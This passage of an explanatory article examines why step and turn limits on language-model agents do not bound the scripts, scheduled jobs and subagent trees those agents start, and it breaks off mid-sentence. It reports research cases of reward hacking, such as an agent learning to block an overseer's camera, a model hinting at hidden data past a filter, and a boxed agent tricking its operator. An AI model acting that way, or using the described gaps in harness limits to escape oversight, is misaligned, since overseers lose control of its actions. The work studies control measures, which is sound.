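# Language-model agent actions that outlive the episode: scripts, scheduled jobs and subagents

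## Agent loops, episodes and what a step limit counts

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose actions as well as words. It can read and change files, run commands, search the web or send messages, and it sees the result of one action before it picks the next. Developers often cap the number of choices an agent may make in one run, a limit that is easy to set and check. But some of the actions within that limit start things that run on their own, such as a script, a scheduled job, a website or a second agent. These can keep running for days or months after the first agent has stopped.

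By itself, a language model only produces text. The harness, ordinary software around the model, gives it the task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* as plan, act, observe and repeat, and they do not count a system without such a loop as an agent. The harness also enforces any limits, because the model can act only through it.

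An episode is one run of this agent loop, from its start until the model finishes or the harness stops it. A step is one pass through the loop, consisting of one decision by the model and the tool calls it makes. A tool call is a request for the harness to run a function, such as a shell command. A step limit is the number of steps after which the harness ends the loop.

### One short episode, counted

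Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, contains a small example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file, auth.ts. The episode runs like this:

1. The model asks for a shell command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file that holds its tests. The harness returns the contents of both.
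3. The model edits auth.ts and, in the same step, runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. The model writes a one-line report and calls no tool. With no tool call to execute, the harness ends the loop.

Anthropic's step limit counts only steps that call tools, so this episode uses three. With a limit of two, the harness would have stopped the loop after the model saw the failures and read the code but before it made the edit, so the bug would still be there. The developer would then get an error instead of a final answer, and could resume the session with a higher limit.

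The limit counts decisions, not actions. Steps 2 and 3 each contain two tool calls, so the three steps contain five calls.

Product documents usually use the word "turn" instead of "step", and their definitions differ. Anthropic's turn is the same as a step here. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes an evaluation tool called Inspect. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines a turn as a single generation by the model, so the closing report also counts and the episode above has four turns. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's answer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By that definition, the same episode is one turn, and one turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. A limit of ten turns is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

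### What a single step can start

The harness waited for both test runs in the example to finish, so they began and ended inside their steps. Now suppose the model does one more thing in step 3.

An agent might start a test watcher, which reruns the tests whenever a file changes, as a background process. The shell doesn't wait for a background process to finish, so the command returns at once and the step ends while the watcher keeps running.

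Or the agent might create a scheduled job by adding a line to cron, the timer program on Unix computers, so that the tests run at two o'clock every night. The tests don't need to be running when the episode ends, because cron starts them later.

A deployment puts software into service. Here the model would copy the corrected login code to the company's public server, which then runs it for every visitor until somebody replaces it or takes it down.

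A subagent is a second agent loop that the agent starts and gives part of its task, such as searching the rest of the project for the same mistake. In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent begins with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response to the agent that started it. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that commercial coding agents already start subagents to work on sub-tasks in parallel. Each loop can have its own step limit, and the limits multiply. In the experiments in *Reason-Plan-ReAct* (2025), a planning agent had 10 steps and the agent that executed its plans had 10 for each question it received, so the worst case was 100 steps.

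A descendant of an agent is anything the agent started, directly or through something else it started. The watcher, the cron job, the server and the subagent are all descendants. An agent can launch one with a single tool call.

An agent's closing message is a poor guide to what it did. Bolin points out that the agent's output also includes the changes its tool calls make to the machine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything that happened in a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The outcome covers only that moment, so a nightly job would appear in it as one line in a configuration file, and the hundreds of later runs would not appear.

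### Why developers limit steps

The usual reason for a step limit is that loops get stuck. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built an early version of the loop, in which a model alternated written reasoning with Wikipedia searches. A frequent error was that the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out. They limited the model to 7 steps on questions that need several facts and 5 on checking claims, and it fell back on reasoning without tools when it ran out of steps. More steps did not improve the results. Of the runs that reached a correct answer, only 0.84% took 7 steps on the first task and 1.33% took 5 on the second.

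Stuck loops cost money, since developers generally pay for each call to a model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could repeat without any effective bound. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, and 65 of the 68 could run up model charges until the budget was gone. One was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for a real one and called the model again, with no cap on retries. Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed failure, but the true share could be higher because the search covered only faults visible in the code. Hou and colleagues also stress that a cap has to cover the cycle that repeats, since a turn cap on an inner agent doesn't stop an outer loop that keeps calling that agent.

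The choice of step limit is a matter of taste and budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as typical, alongside separate limits on tokens (the units of text in which providers measure use), time and money. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) reports a test of several limits on 217 hard questions about videos. The harness forced an answer when steps ran out, and every run ended. Accuracy was 43.8% with a limit of 125 steps and 42.9% with 150, a difference well within the noise, while average token use rose by 19% from the lowest limit to the highest. Extra steps also seem to do little for an agent that has gone wrong early. *Reason-Plan-ReAct* describes giving a plain agent 100 steps on questions where it had run out of its original 20, and concludes that more steps do not rescue a model that has committed to a wrong path.

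Safety researchers have other reasons to favour short horizons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that any plan by an AI to take control of humanity would probably be complex and long, so systems that can plan over long periods are particularly dangerous. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), small error rates compound over a long run, and unattended systems accumulate risk that no single step reveals. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds that a longer task gives an agent more chance to tamper with the tools its overseers rely on, and takes it into situations less familiar to those overseers.

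Much of this research limits how far ahead an agent plans, not how long it runs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that plans only N time steps ahead but keeps acting forever. The agent never tries to build a new capability that would help it only after more than N steps, so an overseer has less to foresee when interpreting its actions.

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, works during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, credits an action with both its immediate reward and the rewards that come later in the episode. MONA credits it with the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future, made without seeing the outcome. In one toy experiment, an agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in.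 With a long enough training horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. The agent with a one-step horizon did not learn to do this. Two experiments with language models showed the same pattern, but their episodes were only two steps long.

A step limit is cruder than either method. It removes the model's later decisions without changing its aims or foresight. This is still useful, since a loop with 30 steps cannot itself carry out a plan that needs 40 decisions. But short runs don't prove that a model has only short-term aims. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses the possibility that developers use short training episodes precisely to create a model that optimises over long periods. Developers also face commercial pressure to build agents that can plan over long periods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes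 that a naive version of short-horizon training might produce agents incapable of long-term planning, which many uses require.

The most important condition Farquhar and colleagues set is that each step be safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm alone. They define the boundary of a step as a reward or a response from the environment that the agent could react to. So a single shell command can be one step whether it lists the files in a folder or sets up a job that will run every night for a year.

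### Decisions, clock time and lifetimes

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the number of decisions the model makes, the clock time the loop takes, and the lifetime of whatever the loop started.

The number of decisions an agent makes doesn't determine how long it runs, because a single command may finish in a second or hang for hours. Inspect therefore has separate limits for turns and clock time. In its examples, UK AISI allows 300 turns in one case and 15 minutes of clock time in another, with a timeout of two or three minutes on each shell command so that one bad command does not use up the whole allowance. Inspect can also limit "working time", which excludes periods when the run is only waiting, for instance for a model provider to accept a request. Background processes may keep working during such a wait, but the limit does not count that time. A run can last much longer than its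 working limit, and UK AISI advises always setting a clock limit as well.

A clock limit still measures only the run, not what the run leaves behind. Suppose the auth.ts episode takes two minutes and the model adds one of the actions below to step 3.

| Extra action in step 3 | Decisions | Clock time of the loop | Lifetime of what it started |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 2 minutes | Over before the loop ends |
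| Starts a test watcher in the background | 4 | 2 minutes | Until the watcher exits or something kills it |
| Adds a nightly test run to cron | 4 | 2 minutes | Until somebody removes the line |
| Deploys the corrected code | 4 | 2 minutes | Until somebody replaces it or takes it down |
| Starts a subagent without waiting for it | 4 | 2 minutes | Until the subagent's own loop ends |

*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an "episodic task", which ends with its objective, from the "long-lived setting" in which it takes place. The setting consists of users, files, rules and procedures whose effects survive individual tasks. A cron line that an agent adds during a task belongs to the setting, so it can still take effect after the task ends.

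A step limit directly limits the number of decisions. It might seem to limit how long processes can run as well, since every process in the table was started by a decision that the harness counted.

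## Why a limit on decisions does not limit how long their effects run

A step limit would also be a time limit if every action took equally long. This is true in the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and one clock tick later it receives a reward and a new state, so a limit of 20 decisions is a limit of 20 ticks. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the model to actions such as picking up an object or travelling to a distant city, which take many ticks and not always the same number.

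They called such an action an option. It has three parts:

- The initiation set contains the states in which the agent can start the option.
- The policy chooses the small actions while the option runs.
- The termination condition gives, for each state the option reaches, the probability that it ends there.

An option for opening a door, for instance, can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always ends after one tick.

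In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of structure to functions and subroutines in a computer program. The comparison is almost literal for a language-model agent. When the model runs a script, the script's code is the policy, and the option ends when the script exits. The script may carry out thousands of operations after a single decision by the model.

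Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent choosing among options faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which each action lasts a random time τ. A full description of an action must therefore include how long it may take as well as which state it may lead to.

A major purpose of options is to reduce the number of decisions an agent has to make. In one example, an agent has to find its way through four rooms joined by hallways. Two rounds of planning with single-cell moves worked out the value of only the cells close to the goal, while two rounds with options that take the agent all the way to a hallway covered every cell in all four rooms.

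In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents that learned their own options while playing Atari games, and penalized them for each new choice of option. Without the penalty, the agents ended up choosing again at every step. The penalty made them keep an option for longer, and in the maze game Amidar they chose again mainly at intersections. A step limit also makes decisions scarce, though it doesn't penalize each one. This is an extrapolation from Atari, but a model trained under a tight limit would have a similar incentive and might learn to pack more work into each call, for example by writing one script instead of issuing 30 commands.

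### Twenty steps of ten minutes

Suppose a loop makes N decisions, and each action finishes before the next decision. Leaving aside the time the model spends generating text, the loop takes

τ1 + τ2 + ... + τN

If an agent can take at most N actions and each lasts at most τmax, their durations add up to at most N × τmax. If even one action has no maximum duration, the total has no maximum either, however small N is.

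With a limit of 20 steps, one tool call per step and 10 minutes per call, the tool calls take at most 20 × 10 = 200 minutes. If the model also takes a minute to make each decision, the total rises to 220 minutes. With three calls per step, run one after another, the tool calls alone could take 600 minutes.

A program can have a low average duration and still have no maximum. Suppose a program checks something every minute, and each check has a 1% chance of ending it. The program runs for 100 minutes on average and will almost surely end eventually. But about one run in 150 lasts more than 500 minutes, and a run can exceed any given number of minutes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) assumes a maximum duration because its proof about the safety of options requires one. The paper names two ways to get a maximum, which are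 to set one explicitly for each option or to run the option inside an episode of finite length.

A timeout also needs a clock. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option can't time out if its ending depends only on the current state, because the state doesn't record how long the option has been running. They therefore allow a broader class of options whose endings can depend on everything that has happened since the option started. Similarly, a script that waits for a file will wait forever if the file never appears, unless the script or the harness tracks the time.

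### Processes that run alongside the loop

All of this assumes that the loop waits for each action to finish. Harb and colleagues call this arrangement call-and-return, in which the agent picks an option, follows it until it ends and then picks another. A background process doesn't fit, because the call that starts it returns at once, well within the 10-minute limit, while the process keeps running.

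Let s1 be the time at which the loop starts its first background process and L1 the lifetime of that process, and so on for the others. The last of them ends at

max(s1 + L1, s2 + L2, ...)

This formula doesn't include the time at which the loop finishes. Suppose the agent with the 200-minute bound starts a script at minute 6 that queries a server for 30 days, and finishes its task at minute 25. The script ends 30 days after minute 6, and would have ended then even if the harness had stopped the loop at minute 7. If the script runs forever, its lifetime has no limit and neither does the maximum.

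The formula also shows that limiting how long each process can run would help more than lowering the step limit. Every process starts within the first 200 minutes, so if none could run longer than 24 hours, they would all end within 27 hours and 20 minutes. Halving the step limit would shorten that by only 100 minutes. Both figures assume that the processes don't start further processes with fresh lifetimes. The number of processes needs a separate limit, since ten scripts that run side by side for an hour do ten hours of work.

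Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan (2001), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions*, studied a formal version of this problem. Their agent starts several options at once, and each ends at its own random time. To prevent interference, the options must control different parts of the environment. For example, a factory robot can't load one part while delivering another, because both jobs control its position, but either job can run alongside an inventory process. Under one rule they consider, the agent decides again when the first option ends and interrupts the rest. Under the other, it waits until the last option ends. Under both rules, the result is still a semi-Markov decision process, and no option is still running when the agent makes its next decision.

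A background process needs a different rule, called "continue", which the same two researchers added in *Learning to Take Concurrent Actions* (2002). When one action ends, the agent makes a new decision while the unfinished actions keep running. To choose well, it needs to know both the state of its surroundings and which actions are still running, the "continue-set". If it started four actions and one has finished, the continue-set contains the other three, and the agent's next choice must include them. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the same schemes for teams of agents and adopts the "continue" version.

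Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan also proved that, in their model, the best policy that may interrupt running actions is at least as good as the "continue" policy, because the interrupting agent has all the same choices and some extra ones. The "continue" policy is at least as good as the best policy that always waits for everything to finish. They tested this with an agent that had to fetch two keys, which took different amounts of time, while walking to doors with two locks. The agent that could interrupt found slightly faster plans than the one that let everything continue, but took longer to learn them.

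Sutton and colleagues stipulate that the end of an episode also ends the current option, and Ascari and colleagues do the same. In ordinary software, someone has to build that rule. Unless the harness or the operating system kills the agent's processes, they can keep running after the agent's loop ends. Sutton and colleagues also show how an agent can improve on its plan by comparing, at every tick, the value of continuing an option with the value of switching to another, but nothing makes that comparison once the loop has ended.

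### Deleted files, scripts and new decisions

Not everything that outlasts a loop goes on doing things. The main differences are these:

| What the loop leaves behind | Example | New actions later | New model decisions later | What stopping it achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An inert result | A deleted log file | No | No | There is nothing to stop |
| A fixed program | A script that deletes old logs every hour | Yes | No | No more deletions, but the lost logs stay lost |
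| A process that calls a model | A subagent told to keep the disk tidy | Yes | Yes | The same, but anything it started may still be running |

Inert results can still cause growing damage. If an agent deletes the only copy of a payroll file, most of the trouble may come at the end of the month. But the agent has already done its part, and someone who checks the disk when the loop ends can find out what is missing.

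A fixed program keeps acting on rules from an earlier decision. Robots often work this way. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes a robot that gets its commands between decisions from its last decision or from a fixed low-level controller. A reviewer can read the program in advance and predict much of what it will do. The log-deleting script's code stays the same, but the files around it change, so it will delete logs that did not exist when the agent wrote it, and these may include one that an investigator needs. Prediction is even harder if the program downloads instructions from a website, because anyone who can edit the site can change what the program does.

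A process that calls a model, such as a subagent, can choose actions that nobody wrote down beforehand. Sutton and colleagues allow for something similar in options that select other options. A reviewer can read a subagent's instructions to learn what it is supposed to achieve, but not which commands it will run. The subagent may also start other processes, and the first loop's step limit doesn't count any of the subagent's decisions.

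### Discounting by time or by decision

Developers can also try to shorten an agent's horizon by making later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each unit of delay. When actions differ in length, how much a reward is discounted depends on whether that unit is a period of time or a decision.

Semi-Markov decision processes normally discount rewards by elapsed time. In *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the reward for each decision has the weight γ^t, where t is the time of that decision. Sutton and colleagues multiply whatever follows an option by γ^k if the option took k ticks. *Retriever* gives the continuous-time version, in which a reward delayed by τ has the weight e^(−λτ) and λ sets how fast rewards lose value. Rewards can also build up during a delay, and *About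 Time* (2025) adds these up at each tick or integrates them over the interval.

Discounting by decision can give very different results from discounting by time. Suppose a script runs for 24 hours and earns a reward of 100 when it finishes, and the agent makes no other decision in the meantime. With γ = 0.9 per decision, the reward is one decision away and is worth 90. With γ = 0.9 per hour, it is worth about 8. An agent that discounts by decision would value the reward equally whether the script took one second or one year. But discounting by time barely reduces the value of a reward that is hundreds of decisions away if the agent makes those decisions within a minute. Harb and colleagues allow separate discount factors, one for rewards from the environment and one for the cost of deciding.

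If a script keeps running after the agent's last decision, its effects are also hard to assign, because there is no later decision to credit them to. A designer could credit them all to the decision that started the script, with almost no discount. Or the designer could ignore them, as the standard theory does by treating the end of an episode as a state with zero reward forever. This choice changes how much the agent values what the script does next week, but not how long the script runs. Discount factors and short training horizons also affect only what the agent values. A timeout would limit how long the script can run.

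### Would a short-sighted agent start anything lasting?

Limits on what an agent values could still be enough to limit how long its effects run. An agent rewarded only for what happens within the episode gains nothing from a script that keeps running afterwards, so it seems to have no reason to start one.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turned this idea into a theoretical design, the boxed myopic agent. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a response and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero. The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after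 leaving, when all its rewards are already fixed, so power in the outside world cannot increase its reward for the episode.

Cohen and colleagues found a possible flaw in this argument, involving a process that starts after the episode. A very capable agent might suspect that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to trick the operator into "initiating a process" outside that changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, nothing in the agent's experience rules this theory out. They propose making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that a model takes more memory if it tracks the outside world as well as the room. Under that assumption, they prove that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will very likely settle eventually on models in which its actions can't raise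 its current reward through the outside world. The proof covers only what happens in the long run, and the design needs far too much computation to build.

A coding agent's commands affect other systems during the episode, so starting a background process can earn it a reward before the episode ends. Suppose the tests pass only while a certain server is running. The agent starts the server to make them pass, and the server stays up after the episode ends, even if the agent has no interest in what happens later.

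MONA, the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, doesn't require a sealed room. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, its immediate reward and its overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to influence later states and rewards too. The result concerns incentives from training, and they say it doesn't guarantee behaviour. For example, if developers succeed in giving a model a certain character, it may pursue aims that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage.

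Even if training works as intended, it removes only one reason for starting a lasting process. Users often ask for such processes. If the user wants the agent to check a server every night, setting up the scheduled job is the task, and the agent earns its reward or approval by doing it. A short-sighted agent doesn't care whether the job has an end date unless the overseer does. Cohen and colleagues notice something similar about threats. Their agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room to get a high reward, and it would then have no incentive to disable the threat, because it doesn't care about the outside world. They consider this a limited danger because the operator can avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room, but a scheduled job runs without anyone's help.

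Agents can also start processes by accident, for instance with a test command that leaves a server running. An agent that places no value on the future has no motive to exploit that server or to shut it down.

Oversight gets harder too, because a script that runs for a month can count as a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink each step only until an overseer can evaluate it accurately, and warn that very long or very consequential steps are very hard to evaluate.

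One of the researchers' experiments suggests that it would be a mistake for an overseer to wait and see what a script does before grading the decision to start it. A model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and the loan decision then had to rely on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. In one version, they graded the rewriting by how well a frozen model made the decision from it. The model in training learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model picked up the hint. The frozen model resembles a script or subagent that finishes the work after the agent's step. If the results of that later work feed back into the agent's reward, the agent again has an incentive to influence later events.

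Judging a long action in advance can work in narrow settings. Ascari and colleagues trained a program to estimate the probability that a whole option would be safe, based on the product of the safety probabilities of its steps. They tested it on a simulated street grid where the agent had to avoid pedestrians and a military zone. When they trained the program beforehand, there were almost no violations on the larger map. When it learned during the test, there were 87% fewer than with an unprotected agent using the same options. But the agent had only four options, each driving to the next intersection in one direction, the safety rules were correct, and the sensor readings had no errors. An overseer reviewing a script that an agent has just written can't count on any of these conditions. Length also matters, because the probabilities multiply. If each action has a 99.9% probability of being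 safe and the risks are independent, the probability that every action is safe is 37% for 1,000 actions and falls towards zero for a script that never ends.

### Why active processes are different

One might object that scripts and scheduled jobs don't obviously deserve separate treatment, because nearly every action has lasting effects. A deleted file stays deleted and a sent email stays sent, so by the formula above these effects also have infinite lifetimes.

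A step limit caps the number of commands an agent can issue, but a script started by one of those commands can keep acting after the loop ends. An agent with 20 steps and three calls per step can issue at most 60 commands. If all of them have finished when the loop ends, the harness has a record of every command, and an overseer can inspect the results. One command may have deleted a million files, so a low count does not mean little damage, but no more commands will follow. If one of the 60 starts a script that acts once a minute, the script performs another 1,440 actions in the first day. None of them counts towards the step limit, and they may take place in circumstances that nobody could have inspected in advance.

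An active process can also be stopped. Killing the log-deleting script saves tomorrow's logs, though not the ones it has already deleted. A time limit can end a process even if nobody notices a problem. While a process runs, it may also keep using computing time, money and the agent's access to other systems.

An inert effect can do more harm than an active one. Losing the only backup of a database, for example, can be far worse than a month of unnecessary test runs. The line between active and inert isn't always clear. An agent that changes one line in a settings file leaves behind only text, but a program that reads the file may behave differently for years. An email can also have lasting effects by prompting a person to act, as the boxed agent's operator might after leaving the room. In practice, the changed settings file counts as active, like a script, because the program will keep acting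 on it until somebody changes it back.

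## Subagents and the turn limits of agent software

A subagent makes its own model decisions, so the effect of a turn limit depends on whose turns count toward it. Agent products handle this differently, and some of their documentation doesn't specify whose turns count. A turn here means one step of the loop, unless a product defines it differently.

### What the limit counts

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the toolkit behind the auth.ts example, the max_turns setting limits the number of turns. The SDK runs the same loop as Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It has no default limit on turns or spending, so developers who want one have to set it.

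An earlier version of Anthropic's guide counted only turns with tool calls, of which the auth.ts episode had three. The current version tells developers to allow one more turn for the closing report. With max_turns set to three, the agent would still edit the file and rerun the tests, but the run would end with an error instead of a report. A developer who saw only the error might assume the bug was still there.

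When a turn contains several tool calls, the harness can run read-only ones, such as file searches, in parallel, but it runs edits and shell commands one after another. Starting a subagent is also a tool call, so a single turn can start several subagents.

The turn count can also start over. Some applications send an agent new messages while it is working. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its limit, the harness handles that message next with a fresh count. An application that queues ten messages could therefore run the agent for up to 200 turns under a limit of 20.

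Hou and colleagues list similar settings in other frameworks: max_turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK (which raises an error when an agent exceeds the limit), max_iterations in LangChain, max_iter in CrewAI and a recursion limit in LangGraph. LangChain's developers warn that disabling max_iterations may cause infinite loops. Developers can't tell much from the names about what one unit of each limit contains.

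Guild, a platform for running agents, counts model calls and tokens. It also stops an agent's program after 10,000 consecutive steps without a pause. A "step" here is an operation in ordinary code, so the rule catches loops that never call a model, which a turn limit would miss. A "turn" in Guild is a whole exchange with an agent, including any commands it runs and any waiting, and can last up to an hour.

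| Setting | What it counts | When the harness checks | When the count starts over | Are subagents included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's max_turns | Model turns, including the closing report | Between turns | With each queued message | Not specified |
| Anthropic's max_budget_usd | Estimated dollars | After each model response | When the user clears the conversation | Yes |
| Guild's call and token budgets, in chats | Model calls, and tokens except cached ones | At each model call | With each user message | Not specified |
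| Guild's call and token budgets, in triggered runs | The same | At each model call | With the next run | Yes, the whole tree |
| Guild's spend budgets | Dollars | Before each model call | Every day, week or month | Yes, if the budget covers the workspace |

### Separate limits for parents and subagents

A developer can set an optional maxTurns for each type of subagent, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The parent's max_turns probably doesn't count its subagents' turns, though Anthropic doesn't say either way. Anthropic states that the spending limit covers subagents but makes no such statement about turns, and the main usage figures at the end of a run cover only the parent's loop. A developer who needs a firm limit on total turns shouldn't rely on the parent's setting.

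In Claude Code, subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main agent by default. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the harness enforces this limit by withholding the tool for starting agents from subagents in the bottom layer. A fork, which is a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation, keeps the tool but gets an error if it uses it in that layer.

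OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, allows deeper nesting by default. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of five, which is also the maximum.

Removing a tool is more reliable than asking a model not to use it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and Claude Code's standard prompt instructs it not to start subagents unless someone asks for them. Anthropic still advises developers to set limits, because the model may not follow the instruction, whereas the harness enforces a limit regardless.

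A subagent can continue its work after reaching maxTurns. The harness returns the subagent's output to the parent, marked as partial, and the parent can resume the subagent with its full history. Anthropic describes this as a new run under the same identity. It doesn't specify whether the new run gets a full set of turns, though there would be little point in resuming otherwise. If it does, a parent can use one of its own turns to give a subagent another 20.

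### How 20 turns become 620

Suppose each agent has 20 turns, the figure in Anthropic's own example of an agent that runs once in a container and exits. The parent starts five subagents, and each of those starts five more. That makes

1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents

and 31 × 20 = 620 turns. The parent accounts for 20 of them, or about 3%. OpenClaw's sample configuration happens to have the same shape, with a depth of 2 and a setting of 5 for children per agent.

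If each agent has T turns and starts b subagents, and there are d levels below the parent, the maximum is

T × (1 + b + b² + ... + b^d)

With five subagents each and 20 turns per agent, the total grows like this:

| Levels below the parent | Agents | Turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 120 |
| 2 | 31 | 620 |
| 3 (Claude Code's default limit) | 156 | 3,120 |
| 5 (OpenClaw's default limit) | 3,906 | 78,120 |

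Depth affects the total number of turns much more than the turn limit does. In the two-level example, halving the turn limit would leave 310 turns, while removing the lowest level would leave 120. Real trees will usually be far smaller than these maximums, because most subagents should finish early and many have no reason to delegate.

Elapsed time is a poor indicator of how large a tree of subagents has grown. Suppose each turn takes a minute and all the agents at one level can run in parallel. The longest chain in the two-level tree is a parent, a subagent and that subagent's own subagent, which take 60 turns in total. All 620 turns in the tree could finish in about an hour, while a single agent would need more than ten hours.

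The example assumes five subagents per agent, but no Claude Code setting guarantees that number. By default, Claude Code allows 20 subagents to run at once, counting those at every level, so the 30 in the example could not all run at the same time. Anthropic sets no limit on how many the model can start over a session. When the model tries to exceed the limit of 20, the harness returns an error with an instruction not to retry, and the model can start new subagents once others have finished.

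A limit on how many agents run at once slows the growth of a tree of subagents but doesn't cap the total number. A parent with 20 turns could start 20 subagents in each of its first 19 turns and use the last for its closing report, as long as each batch finished before the next began. That would be 380 subagents with up to 20 turns each, or 7,600 turns in total, even if subagents couldn't start their own subagents.

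The limit of 20 also has gaps. Resuming a finished subagent takes up a slot, but the harness doesn't check whether one is free, so resumed subagents can push the number above 20. Sessions using the "ultracode" effort setting are exempt. Claude Code can also run workflows, in which a script coordinates dozens or hundreds of agents, and teams of agents in separate sessions. Both have their own limits. An agent with shell access might also launch another copy of Claude Code as an ordinary command, which would start a new session with its own counts.

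### What happens to subagents when the parent stops

A parent agent that waits for a subagent can't finish before it does. But a subagent in the SDK starts in the background by default, and its report arrives in a later turn, so the parent may finish while the subagent is still working.

According to Anthropic, when the program runs from the command line with no user present, it stays open after the parent's final result until the background subagents finish. If it waits idle for ten consecutive minutes, it stops them and discards their partial results. A developer can change or remove this limit, but without it a stuck subagent could keep the program open indefinitely. Background shell commands follow a different rule.

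The spending limit is stricter. When a run reaches it, the harness starts no more subagents and stops any still running in the background. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the same happens when the parent reaches max_turns. This gap matters because a developer who sets max_turns may well assume that everything stops with the parent.

The agents that a subagent starts can also outlast it. A subagent normally waits for them to finish, but in the SDK and in runs from the command line, they start in the background if a developer switches off the feature that lets Claude create forks. An agent that outlasts the subagent that started it then reports to the main agent instead.

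According to Anthropic, the harness also aborts a subagent by default after about ten minutes without output from the model, and reports the failure to the parent. Each new piece of output restarts the timer, so this catches a subagent that has frozen but not one that keeps producing output without making progress.

The model can send a message to restart a subagent that it stopped itself. If the user stopped the subagent, the harness rejects the message and notifies the model that somebody cancelled the agent.

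### Limits on the whole tree and on spending

Guild's budgets for triggered runs, which start without a chat message, avoid the multiplication. Guild counts model calls and tokens across the full tree of agents for the entire run. A limit of 100 calls would give the 31 agents in the example about three each, and it would stay at 100 if they started 300 more agents.

In chats, Guild's count restarts whenever the user sends a message. That makes some sense, because a person who writes the next message has at least had a chance to look at the last answer, while nobody has that chance in the middle of a triggered run. But ten messages allow ten times the budget, and a trigger that fires every hour gets a new budget each time.

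Guild's spend budgets can cover those repeats, because they add up costs over a day, a week or a month. An administrator has to switch them on and can set them for a workspace, an agent or a user. User budgets don't block triggered runs that have no person attached, such as those started through Guild's programming interface. An administrator who wants to limit unattended agents therefore needs a budget for the workspace or the agent.

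Anthropic's spending limit also covers the parent and all its subagents together. Unlike the turn count, the total spent carries over from one message to the next. The harness can check the total only after a model response arrives, because the cost depends on how many tokens the response used. A run can therefore exceed the limit by the cost of one response, plus whatever the subagents spend before they stop.

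A run with many subagents can exceed its spending limit by a large amount. Suppose the limit is $5 and a run has spent $4.90. The parent's next response costs $0.20, which takes the total to $5.10. If 20 subagents are running and each spends another $0.20 before it stops, the final cost is $9.10. Anthropic tells developers to leave headroom for this. Guild checks its spend budgets before each call and blocks calls once the money has run out. However, a call that starts with one cent left may still cost more than a cent.

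Token counts are a poor measure of spending. Guild leaves cached tokens out of its count, although providers charge for them. A workspace can also raise its limit to 20 billion input tokens, which Guild estimates would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The company warns that this higher limit doesn't control costs.

Money and tokens are poor measures of how many decisions agents make. If a developer switches to a model that costs a tenth as much per turn, the same $5 buys ten times as many turns. A spending limit in the harness also won't stop a script that a subagent has already started if the script doesn't call a model.

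### Loops that no limit covers

All these limits fail if they sit in the wrong place, as the July 2026 study by Hou and colleagues, *When Agents Do Not Stop*, shows. The program they built to find unbounded loops, which they call infinite agentic loops, reads source code without running it. It works in four stages:

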